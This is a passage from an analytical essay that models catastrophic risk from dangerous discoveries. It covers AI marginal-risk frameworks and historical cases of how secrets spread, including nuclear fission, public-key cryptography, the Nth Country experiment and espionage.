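Most of the measures described so far would reduce a danger without removing it. This may be worth a great deal on the graded view, though it is hardly worth doing on the all-or-nothing view. We can use a simple model to work out how much a reduction is worth.

### A formula for the risk

Suppose a discovery allows people to cause a catastrophe. Let N be the number of actors (individuals, groups or states) able to use it, p the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The yearly rate of catastrophe is then:

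r = N × p × s

Containment mainly lowers N, policing and deterrence lower p, and defences lower s.

If the yearly rate r stays constant, the chance of a catastrophe within T years is 1 − exp(−rT). The formula comes from multiplying together the chances of getting through each year safely. At r = 0.1, the chance of a safe year is about 90 per cent, but the chance of 30 in a row is only 5 per cent. If r changes over time, the sum of the yearly rates replaces rT.

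The table gives five cases over 30 years, with p = 1 in 10,000 and s = 0.1. Where there is a defence, it arrives after ten years and cuts s to 0.01. All these numbers are invented and don't describe any real technology.

| Actors | Defence | Total of yearly rates | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | None | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10,000 throughout | None | 3 | 95% |
| 100 for ten years, then 10,000 | None | 2.01 | 87% |
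| 10,000 throughout | From year ten | 1.2 | 70% |
| 100 for ten years, then 10,000 | From year ten | 0.21 | 19% |

In the third case, for instance, ten years at a rate of 0.001 a year add 0.01 to the total, and twenty years at 0.1 a year add 2.

### Delay with and without a defence

Without a defence, ten years of containment lower the risk only from 95 to 87 per cent, though the delay still has some value. With 10,000 actors from the start, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not within seven years, and containment extends that to about seventeen. But once the knowledge has spread, each year is as dangerous as it would have been without containment.

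The defence without containment does better, with a risk of 70 per cent, but it arrives too late to prevent most of the danger. The ten undefended years account for 1.0 of the total of 1.2. Containment removes almost exactly that part, so the two measures together reduce the risk to 19 per cent. Containment therefore lowers the risk by 8 percentage points if no defence is coming and by 51 if one is.

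If the secret leaks after five years instead of ten, the risk with the defence rises from 19 to about 51 per cent. Keeping the secret for twenty years lowers the risk only to about 11 per cent, because by then the defence provides most of the protection.

These figures also assume that secrecy doesn't delay the defence. If secrecy kept so many researchers away that the defence arrived in year twenty, the risk would be 67 per cent, only slightly below the 70 per cent with no containment.

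### When the two views agree

When the total of the yearly rates is small, the risk is nearly proportional to it, so halving the number of actors roughly halves the risk. When the total is high, the same measures reduce the risk much less. If the total is 50, a defence that cuts s tenfold lowers the total to 5, but the risk is still more than 99 per cent.

The two views therefore lead to nearly the same answer when the yearly rates add up to well over 3 even after people have done everything they realistically can to contain the discovery and defend against it. Bostrom's easy nukes would be an example.

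Risk also grows with the length of the period. With 100 actors and no defence, it is 3 per cent over 30 years, 63 per cent over 1,000 years and 95 per cent over 3,000. Any constant rate makes a catastrophe almost certain eventually, so people who care about the very long run have some reason to side with the all-or-nothing view. Defenders of the graded view can answer them only if the rate keeps falling. If it started at 0.01 a year and halved every decade, the yearly rates would never add up to more than 0.2, and the risk over all future time would be about 18 per cent.

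### Sotos's model of civilisation's lifetime

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos built a very similar model to explain why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations. Its two parameters are E, the number of entities that control a means of ending civilisation, and P, the yearly chance that a given entity uses it. He assumes that entities act independently, that both parameters stay constant, and that civilisation ends the first time any entity acts. The chance of surviving y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), which gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(E × P) years.

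In Sotos's model every attempt succeeds, so s is always 1. Defences affect risk through E, which counts only entities that can both obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. Sotos puts E at about 2 for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though bomb designs are comparatively well known.

Sotos worries that biotechnology will make E much larger. To estimate how many people might be able to exploit a future genetic technique, he searched PubMed for articles on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. If E reached 10,000 and P were only 1 in 10 million, civilisation would have a 1 per cent chance of ending within about ten years. If a million hospital staff could engineer contagious viruses, P would have to be below 1 in a billion to keep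 the risk that low, which he suspects is impossible given human nature. If E grows by 1 per cent a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190.

Sotos concludes that human civilisation has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about P. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the inputs. Writing five papers on genetic techniques does not make someone able to end civilisation, and Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms. P is also a guess, and with E at 180,000, lowering it from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion raises the median from about 39 years to about 3,900.

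His treatment of defence is more useful. The example above assumed a single defence that worked permanently, but Sotos expects new attacks to keep appearing, each needing its own countermeasure. If biology allowed a million different attacks and each took a year to counter, civilisation would be exposed for a million years. One counter-argument is that broad defences, such as better masks, work against many pathogens at once, but Sotos notes that somebody still has to decide, correctly and in time, to use them.

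### Actors who differ and actors who influence each other

Both models treat the actors as interchangeable and independent. An average p of 1 in 10,000 could describe 10,000 people who are all very slightly dangerous, or 9,999 who would never try and one who tries every year. The yearly rate is the same in both cases, but stopping one person could remove the whole risk in the second case and almost none of it in the first. Similarly, a barrier that keeps out 99 per cent of users may reduce the danger by much less than 99 per cent, because determined people work hardest to get past it. In the extreme case Sotos describes, one capable person is certain to act, and civilisation's expected lifetime is zero however restrained everyone else is.

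A war or a new ideology can make many actors more willing to attack at the same time, and one successful attack can inspire imitators. Defences can also fail together. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) discusses this problem for open-weight AI models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and modify. When many applications depend on a few such models, a single flaw can cause failures in all of them. The original developer can publish a fix but can't make anyone install it.

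### When nobody knows the probability

The hardest number to estimate is p, because nobody has a record of how often people with a civilisation-ending technology try to use it, and any such record would come too late to be useful.

Sotos claims that allowing P to vary around the same mean can only shorten civilisation's survival. This is true if P differs between actors, but not if they all share one unknown value. Suppose there are 10,000 actors and no defence, and p has the same value for all of them, equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 19 in 100,000. The mean is still 1 in 10,000, but the risk over 30 years is either 26 per cent or nearly 100 per cent. The average of the two is 63 per cent, well below the 95 per cent in the table.

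Uncertainty can also make a small risk much larger. With 100 actors, the best guess for p gives a risk of 3 per cent. If there is a one-in-ten chance that this guess is far too low and p is really 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 12 per cent, and more than three-quarters of it comes from that possibility. A government should therefore plan for more than its best guess, and ask how bad the risk could plausibly be and how much it would cost to guard against that.

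### Weighing harm against benefit

The formula counts only harm, but dangerous research usually has benefits as well. In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas considers how scientists and regulators might weigh the two. In his example, a simplified version of the dispute over bird flu experiments, a scientist is deciding whether to investigate how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. The knowledge has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5 per cent chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000. Douglas multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. On average, the vaccine saves 2,500 lives and the attack kills 5,000 people, so the project has an expected net loss of 2,500 lives and the scientist should not go ahead.

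Douglas assumes for simplicity that nobody else will make the discovery. In reality, someone else might, so the scientist would have to compare the expected value of doing the research with that of leaving it to others. The scientist usually has other options too, such as publishing only part of the results.

The verdict is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows. If the chance of an attack were 2.5 per cent instead of 5, the expected gains and losses would be equal. Douglas accepts this problem and discusses five others:

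- There may be no common scale for measuring everything that matters, including health, privacy and fairness.
- People's estimates are biased, for instance by whatever has happened recently.
- The calculation can take so much time and expertise that it does more harm than good.
- It may be rational to avoid risk even when the expected value is the same. A project equally likely to do great good or equally great harm has an expected value of zero, like doing nothing, but many people would rather do nothing.
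- A scientist may be less responsible for an attack that she foresees but doesn't intend, and that somebody else carries out.

Douglas asks how much of the method would survive if these criticisms succeeded, without judging whether they do. People could treat the expected value as an imperfect guide and depart from it for good reasons. Regulators could do the calculation while scientists followed simpler rules. Even someone who doesn't think the action with the highest expected value is always best could treat it as the default and ask for an argument before choosing another.

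This is a reasonable defence, but risk aversion is a more serious problem for catastrophes than for his flu example. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 8,000. Many people would consider the first much worse, because nobody would be left to recover. An expected-value calculation can reflect this only if it includes the end of civilisation as a harm in addition to the deaths, and people disagree about how much weight that harm should have.

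### Harms that happen repeatedly

For bounded harms such as fraud and cybercrime, the measure that matters is the expected loss over a year, found by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The chance of at least one successful attack is the wrong measure because it was already close to 100 per cent before AI and will stay there.

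In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used these four factors to estimate how AI changes the annual economic damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they first estimated the damage with little or no use of AI. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI systems with particular scores on two tests of hacking ability. Nine security experts made these estimates for one scenario, and language models playing the role of experts made them at larger scale.

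In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. No single factor explained most of the increase. Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in expected damage. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, for example, the expected damage would be about five times as large.

The human experts disagreed much more about the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but they argue that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), adds that real losses can show such estimates to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and annual losses stay flat, its makers know they need to revise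 it. Nobody can check an estimate of civilisation-ending risk this way, so a long run of safe years provides only weak evidence that the rate is low.

How long civilisation lasts depends heavily on whether people can recover from an attack. Sotos cites an earlier model by Cooper (2013), in which ten billion people each have a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. That would mean about a thousand attacks in the first year, so under Sotos's rule that the first attack ends everything, civilisation would last less than a day. In Cooper's model, it lasts 8,000 years on average before the population falls below 4,000. This is probably because each attack leaves a smaller population, which includes fewer attackers and can grow again.

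### Marginal risk

People in AI policy often ask about a release's **marginal risk**, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known framework for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. An analyst first identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then establishes how large the risk would be without open-weight models and what defences would already exist. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that the models increase the risk and considers how easily defenders could respond. Finally, the analyst states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

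The framework was a response to studies that treated a model as dangerous because it could produce dangerous information. A language model that describes pandemic viruses adds little risk if the same description is already on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of how people might misuse open-weight models and found that six had not covered every step of the framework. They stressed that these studies could still be right about the danger, but that the studies did not by themselves show that open-weight models increased it.

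Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws. Attackers had long had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open-weight model. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users could adapt open-weight image models to depict a particular person, many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and the images had already harmed people.

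The conclusion about security flaws dates from early 2024. Less than two years later, Murray and colleagues could cite real cases in which AI had meaningfully helped attackers. Kapoor and colleagues expected the framework's answers to change as models and defences improved, so these cases don't count against it. They also acknowledged that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

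Since then, developers have widely adopted the idea of marginal risk but measured it against different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with mature safety-critical industries, most of which check whether the risk remaining after safety measures meets a predefined standard. The term's meaning also varies. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses "marginal risk" for the new or amplified threats themselves.

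How risky a new model appears can depend on the baseline it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Against the second baseline, every new model can appear to add little risk while the total keeps growing. If each release raised the yearly rate of catastrophe 10 per cent above its previous level, 24 releases would raise it almost tenfold.

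The formula at the start of this section also shows that marginal risk can be smallest where total risk is greatest. With 100 actors and no defence, adding another 100 raises the 30-year risk by almost 3 percentage points. With 10,000 actors, adding 100 raises it by only about 0.15 points, because a catastrophe is already very likely. A reader of *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the same point about AI developers. In his example, each developer has an 80 per cent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone and only a 10 per cent chance of making it safe. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 86 per cent, and a third adds only about 3 points. The third developer could call its marginal risk small, even though nobody would call the situation acceptable. The post itself argues that developers should coordinate to avoid unacceptable risks instead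 of each measuring only its own contribution.

Some companies have used a competitor's model as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks did so explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to conclude that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it promised to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's framework at the time contained a similar provision, and the company committed to press the US government for regulation if it used that provision.

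The reasoning is sound only when every would-be attacker can already use the rival's model, so that a second one adds nothing to N or s. But Williams and colleagues point out that attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. Some attackers might know only the more famous product. The reasoning doesn't apply to accidents, because harmful advice to users in distress becomes more common as more people use models with weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a company could assess a rival's safeguards accurately, since much of the relevant information is secret.

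A limit on total risk would stop small increases from adding up indefinitely, but developers have not set a measurable one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers described the outcomes they wanted to avoid, but none stated how much risk they would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. As a partial remedy for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend acting at lower levels of dangerous capability than for closed models, because the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw access once the weights are public.

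## How a secret discovery reaches others

The worked example of a discovery contained for ten years did not show how long people can actually keep one secret. A secret discovery can reach others by several routes. Other researchers may make it independently, and will do so more easily if they know it is possible. They may guess from a sudden silence that someone is working on it. Spies may steal it, or people who know it may let it slip. Measures that block one of these routes often don't block the others.

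### Independent rediscovery

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples" and wrote that the history of science contains thousands of them. They suggested to him that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers work on the problem. If so, a government that hides a discovery can expect others to find it before long.

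Merton himself said the inevitability holds only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. A list of multiples leaves out the scientists who worked on the same problem and failed, so it can't be used to work out how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If funders reduce the number of people working on a problem far enough, he warned, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He was addressing agencies that wanted to avoid paying for the same research twice, but the point also applies to secrecy, because a government that recruits most of a field's specialists into a secret project removes the people most likely to repeat its discoveries in public.

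Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's claim using citation records for about 40 million journal articles, whereas Merton's data had covered 264 cases. They looked for influential papers that had displaced an earlier one, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper and stopped citing the old. When several papers displaced the same predecessor, they counted them as a multiple discovery. They concluded that breakthroughs do tend to come in multiples, but not in the pattern Merton had assumed. Under his model, a Poisson distribution, discoveries with many discoverers would be extremely rare, but a few discoveries in the data had far more discoverers than the model predicts.

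Replacing the same predecessor is limited evidence that two papers are independent discoveries, because their results may differ and one may be based partly on the other. Li and colleagues give the double-helix structure of DNA as one example, crediting it separately to Watson and Crick and to Franklin and Gosling. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's unpublished X-ray data when they built their model.

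Lists of famous multiple discoveries also can't show how common rediscovery is among all discoveries. *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy's review of the research on innovation, collects several attempts to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but the answers about current work imply a risk of only about 2.5 per cent per project. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein model in a shared database before publication, found that more than one independent team had worked on 2.9 per cent of proteins. For US patents, the rate of simultaneous invention was about 0.02 per cent.

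Clancy uses these figures to make a rough forecast. If a researcher drops an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. But important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the yearly chance of publication is 10 per cent, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after 20 years falls to 12 per cent. Half of all secrets would survive about 27 years at 2.5 per cent a year, but only between six and seven years at 10 per cent.

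Clancy's estimates are very uncertain, because the yearly chance may rise as surrounding knowledge accumulates or fall as researchers move on to other topics. Long separations between scientific communities give some independent evidence. During the First World War, research in the Allied countries and in the Central Powers grew less similar each year, and American mathematicians found much that was new to them when Soviet work became easily available around 1990. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and found that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on similar problems.

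Clancy concludes that ideas are most likely to be rediscovered when people can see their importance in advance. Ideas that look minor at first but turn out to matter later may not be rediscovered for a very long time. Secrecy is therefore less likely to contain a weapon that many governments want, because such a weapon draws many researchers. An obscure finding with a hidden dangerous use might stay unknown for decades if its discoverer said nothing.

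### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

In the early 1970s, GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, made a discovery of the first kind, public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand, for example by sending it with a courier. Public-key cryptography removes this need because the recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps private the only key that can decrypt it.

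James Ellis of GCHQ proposed in 1970 that such a system was possible. According to Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, he took his inspiration from an unknown researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories during the Second World War, who had suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, while the receiver, who knew what had been added, could subtract it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks found a practical method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. (NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, a tribute by GCHQ's American counterpart, credits the 1973 system to Ellis, but other accounts give it to Cocks.)

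Outside researchers made the same discoveries within a few years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method of key agreement in 1976, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman announced the factoring method, now called RSA, in 1977. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie* confirms that Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work. The secret lasted six years for the general idea, four for the factoring method and two for key agreement. According to O'Reilly's textbook account, Ellis and his colleagues had much the same motive as Diffie and Hellman, which helps explain why the gap was short. Anyone who ran a large communications network could see that distributing keys was a problem worth solving.

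GCHQ kept its own part in the discovery secret for much longer, until December 1997, when it published the first of six internal papers on the subject. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reported that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. GCHQ could not keep others from making the same discovery, but it could hide its own role for 27 years because nobody could work that out from mathematics.

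### The attempt to stop the fission papers

In the case of nuclear fission, a scientist tried to organise secrecy before a government did. Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and wanted to keep the idea quiet from early on, but he got little sympathy in Britain. Spencer Weart writes in Physics Today (1976) that colleagues suspected Szilard of wanting money when he applied for patents, and that they found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. Even scientists who worried about the consequences of their work tended to think that secrecy would corrupt science as well as slow it down. Szilard was testing elements for a possible chain reaction, and had not quite reached uranium, when he learned in New York in January 1939 that Hahn, Strassmann, Frisch and Meitner had discovered that the uranium nucleus could split.

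A chain reaction was possible only if each splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, and no one yet knew whether it did. On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French research in Paris. As Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suggested that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if uranium turned out to emit neutrons and a chain reaction might be possible. He also sent a telegram to Frederick Lindemann at Oxford. He was not yet presenting an agreed American position, because the physicists around him had reached no definite conclusion.

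Within weeks, on 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in an experiment at Columbia University. Enrico Fermi was doing similar work on another floor of the same building, as was Joliot-Curie's team in Paris. All three groups found that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed, according to a US Energy Department history published by OSTI. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to hold back the results, while Fermi wanted to publish. Both sides thought they were being cautious, but Szilard took caution to mean assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions, while Fermi took it to mean playing down a possibility that nobody had confirmed. After a long discussion in Washington in mid-March, Fermi said he would accept the majority's wish.

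Within a day or two, Szilard and Fermi learned that the French had published. Joliot-Curie declined to cooperate afterwards, and the embargo collapsed about two months after Szilard's first letter. Fermi had been willing to go along, but one team with the same result was enough to break the agreement. Szilard seems to have had nothing to offer the French in return for their silence. He was asking them, before any war had started, to give up credit for a discovery because of a weapon that might never work.

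The second attempt at secrecy went better. Europe had been at war since September 1939 when Fermi, a year after the first embargo failed, measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The result indicated whether graphite, a cheap form of carbon, could be used in a reactor. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, thought Fermi should not publish it, and this time Fermi agreed to keep it back. In Germany, Walther Bothe made his own measurement and got a discouraging answer, so German physicists gave up on graphite. They might have looked again if they had read Fermi's result. This is probably the best evidence that fission secrecy slowed a rival, though the effect depended on a German error that the Americans could not have foreseen.

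Other physicists began to ask before publishing. In May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a copy of a speculative letter about obtaining atomic energy from the common form of uranium and asked whether he should withhold it. The Physical Review, the main American physics journal, agreed to hold back important advances for fear that Germany would use them, according to an article relayed in karvind's Slashdot post *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*. According to a 2021 book review in Inference, the discoverers of plutonium submitted two letters to the journal, but the details did not appear until after the war.

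Szilard had asked for restraint in peacetime from competing scientists in three countries. The later arrangement mainly needed the cooperation of American physicists and a few journal editors, most of whom now feared the same enemy.

### What silence gives away

The Americans' restraint in publishing inadvertently alerted a Soviet physicist to their bomb project. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, two Soviet physicists, reported in the Physical Review that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, without a neutron hitting them. No American physicists responded, though the two might have expected them to. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, Flerov looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin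 to urge a Soviet project.

JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, calls the missing response one of the foundations of the Soviet belief in an American bomb project. It also mentions another possible reason for the silence, which is that the August 1939 pact between Stalin and Hitler gave Americans good cause to avoid the Soviet Union. The letter was not the only reason for the Soviet decision, because spies in Britain had already sent Moscow reports of work on a bomb.

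The more surprising the absence of papers was, the more Flerov could learn from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that another country has a secret project. If it has one, there is a 90 per cent chance that its physicists will stop publishing. If it has none, there is only a 5 per cent chance that the journals will go quiet for some other reason. When they do go quiet, the reader should raise the estimate from 10 to about 67 per cent. But if the chance of a quiet period without a secret project is 30 per cent, the estimate should rise only to 25 per cent. Fission had been among the busiest subjects in physics in 1939, so its disappearance from the journals was hard to explain without a secret project.

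An organisation that understands this can leave a smaller gap, for instance by imposing secrecy before a field becomes active or by letting its scientists keep publishing harmless papers. Both are difficult once many people know that the field is promising. But silence reveals much less than a stolen document. Flerov learned that someone thought a bomb was worth the effort, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms, but he learned nothing about how to make one.

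### The Smyth Report

The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible. A few days later, the US government released an official history of its bomb project by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist. The Smyth Report covered the underlying physics, the organisation of the work and the general methods used to produce fissile material. Smyth left out the details of how the bombs themselves worked. One purpose of the report was to make clear to project scientists what they could and could not discuss.

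For a country starting from nothing, the most useful information in the report may have been which methods had worked on an industrial scale. A country choosing among several expensive methods can waste years on one that fails, and the report reduced that risk.

The report also helped outsiders infer more. In the autumn of 1945, William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars to work out how the bomb functioned, without access to secret information. They started from Smyth's account and extrapolated where their knowledge of physics allowed, according to Physics Today's *Openness and secrecy* (2012). By early 1946 they had compiled their notes into a dense technical volume for publication. The War Department had thought the official report safe to release, but it did not think the same of the physicists' volume.

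Many who had worked on the bomb believed that secrecy was futile. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* relates that the former project scientists who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". They thought Soviet physicists were just as capable as Americans, so withholding scientific information would slow another nuclear power only slightly. According to CERN Courier, Szilard, once the leading advocate of secrecy, was among the Chicago scientists who warned during the war that others could make bombs if they had fissile material. His change of position makes sense, because the question in 1939 was whether a bomb was possible, and by the end of the war the answer would soon be public.

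### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two main American centres for designing nuclear weapons, tested how much a capable outsider could work out from open sources. Analysts at the time spoke of an unknown "Nth country" that might be the next to build a bomb. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains declassified government records, show how the laboratory set up the experiment.

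The experiment began with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. They had to design a weapon with a militarily significant yield, so that building a few would noticeably affect a small country's foreign relations. They had computers and technical help, but could use only unclassified literature and had to avoid all contact with classified information.

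The laboratory worried that its own experts might give something away by accident, so the physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. That way, nobody could react to a good idea with a raised eyebrow. When the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it on paper, and weapons designers they never met calculated the result and sent it back, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026).

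The laboratory had expected the experiment to take a year. It took three, with the physicists working part-time for a total of about three person-years. They finished a draft of their final report in December 1966, and the hypothetical test of their design followed in April 1967. They had chosen to design the harder of the two types of bomb the United States used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory remarked that a real government might care less about interesting physics and more about quick results.

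Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing officials around the country without knowing whether they had succeeded. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them only after their last talk at Livermore that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a lorry.

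The result is strong evidence that secrecy about basic bomb design was already a weak barrier by the mid-1960s. Still, Nautilus goes too far in concluding that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. The experiment involved one small team whose members were not typical. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and the laboratory had selected them for their ability to do independent research. The calculated test results also helped the team, because an isolated team would have had to run the real experiments or trust its own calculations.

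The participants in the experiment also had two advantages over the wartime scientists. A large literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors had appeared since 1945, some of it through Atoms for Peace, an American programme to spread civilian nuclear technology. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which Dobson later called their big advantage over Fermi and Teller. So the experiment can't show how long the secret would have lasted if nobody had used a bomb or published the Smyth Report.

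Nobody built the weapon, so the conclusion that it would have worked remained an expert judgement. Dobson and Selden thought their design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Working on paper also avoided nearly all the expense of making a weapon. The project estimated that plants to produce plutonium would typically cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. The difficulty of turning such a design into a weapon is a separate matter from how the design reaches others.

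The US government still keeps much of the experiment's record secret. Under American law, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person used only public sources. Energy Department reviewers have also withheld the list of unclassified publications that the physicists consulted. The list would be an attention hazard even if every item on it is in a library.

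### Espionage

Spies can pass on results that are hard to rediscover or infer. During the Second World War, spies gave the Soviet Union blueprints and other documents from the American atomic bomb project. The best known was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the project with the British team and confessed in 1950.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union range from about 18 months to three years. In 1951, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, so his estimate implies a saving of two to three years.

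The difference depends partly on which task was holding the project up. A country needs both a working design and enough fissile material to build a bomb. Suppose the material takes four years, and the design takes five years without spies and two with them. The spies make the bomb arrive only one year sooner, because the country must still wait for the material. If the material takes six years, stolen designs save no time. Historians who think uranium and plutonium were the main Soviet bottleneck therefore tend to give the spies less credit, unless they think the stolen papers also sped up production.

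It is also hard to tell what the Soviet Union would have known without spies. Soviet physicists could read the Smyth Report, and they knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Counting only what spies added to this gives a lower estimate of how much spying helped than counting everything they sent from 1941 onwards, including the early reports that helped persuade Soviet leaders to start a bomb program.

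Stolen documents also took work to use. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, points out that the spies obtained explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, rather than tacit knowledge. Soviet scientists had to check the documents for mistakes and deliberate deception. When the Soviet archives began to open in the early 1990s, retired intelligence officers stressed the spies' contribution and physicists stressed their own work, but both groups had reasons to favour their own account.

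When a secret is stolen rather than rediscovered, the side that loses it gets no announcement. The American government learned that Fuchs had handed over information only years after he did it. Williams notes in *The Fuchs Case* that officials then hid from the public how they had discovered his spying.

### Leaks and travelling experts

Some information gets out without spies or deliberate disclosure. The Nth Country physicists reported coming across several possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the open literature. Reviewers have since removed the details, so outsiders can't judge how much these leaks helped.

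A publication that seems harmless can also become useful much later. Carrigan gives the example of a 1960 report by the engineer Gernot Zippe on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Its specifications later helped Iraqi scientists with their own centrifuge work, which whoever approved the report's release could hardly have planned for.

People also carry knowledge. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would work for countries that wanted a bomb, so they paid many to do peaceful research at home. Carrigan found that this exodus never happened. Countries that built nuclear weapons, or made real progress towards them, had almost always relied on their own citizens and sent some of them abroad for training. South Africa sent scientists to American and European laboratories in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly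 to learn about peaceful uses, and later used such expertise for weapons. As recently as 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, while the United States and Russia were mainly watching for Russians who might leave.

### How long secrets last

The table shows roughly how long some of these secrets lasted, which depends on whom they were meant to be kept from. The design of the first plutonium bomb, for example, reached Soviet intelligence within months but stayed hidden from the public for many years.

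| Secret | Start | Lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium releases neutrons when it splits | March 1939 | Weeks | Rediscovery in Paris, then publication |
| American fission research has gone secret | 1940 | About 2 years | Flerov's inference from missing papers |
| Details of the discovery of plutonium | December 1940 | About 5 years | Publication after the war |
| Design of the first plutonium bomb | 1945 | Months | Espionage |
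| General idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 6 years | Rediscovery |
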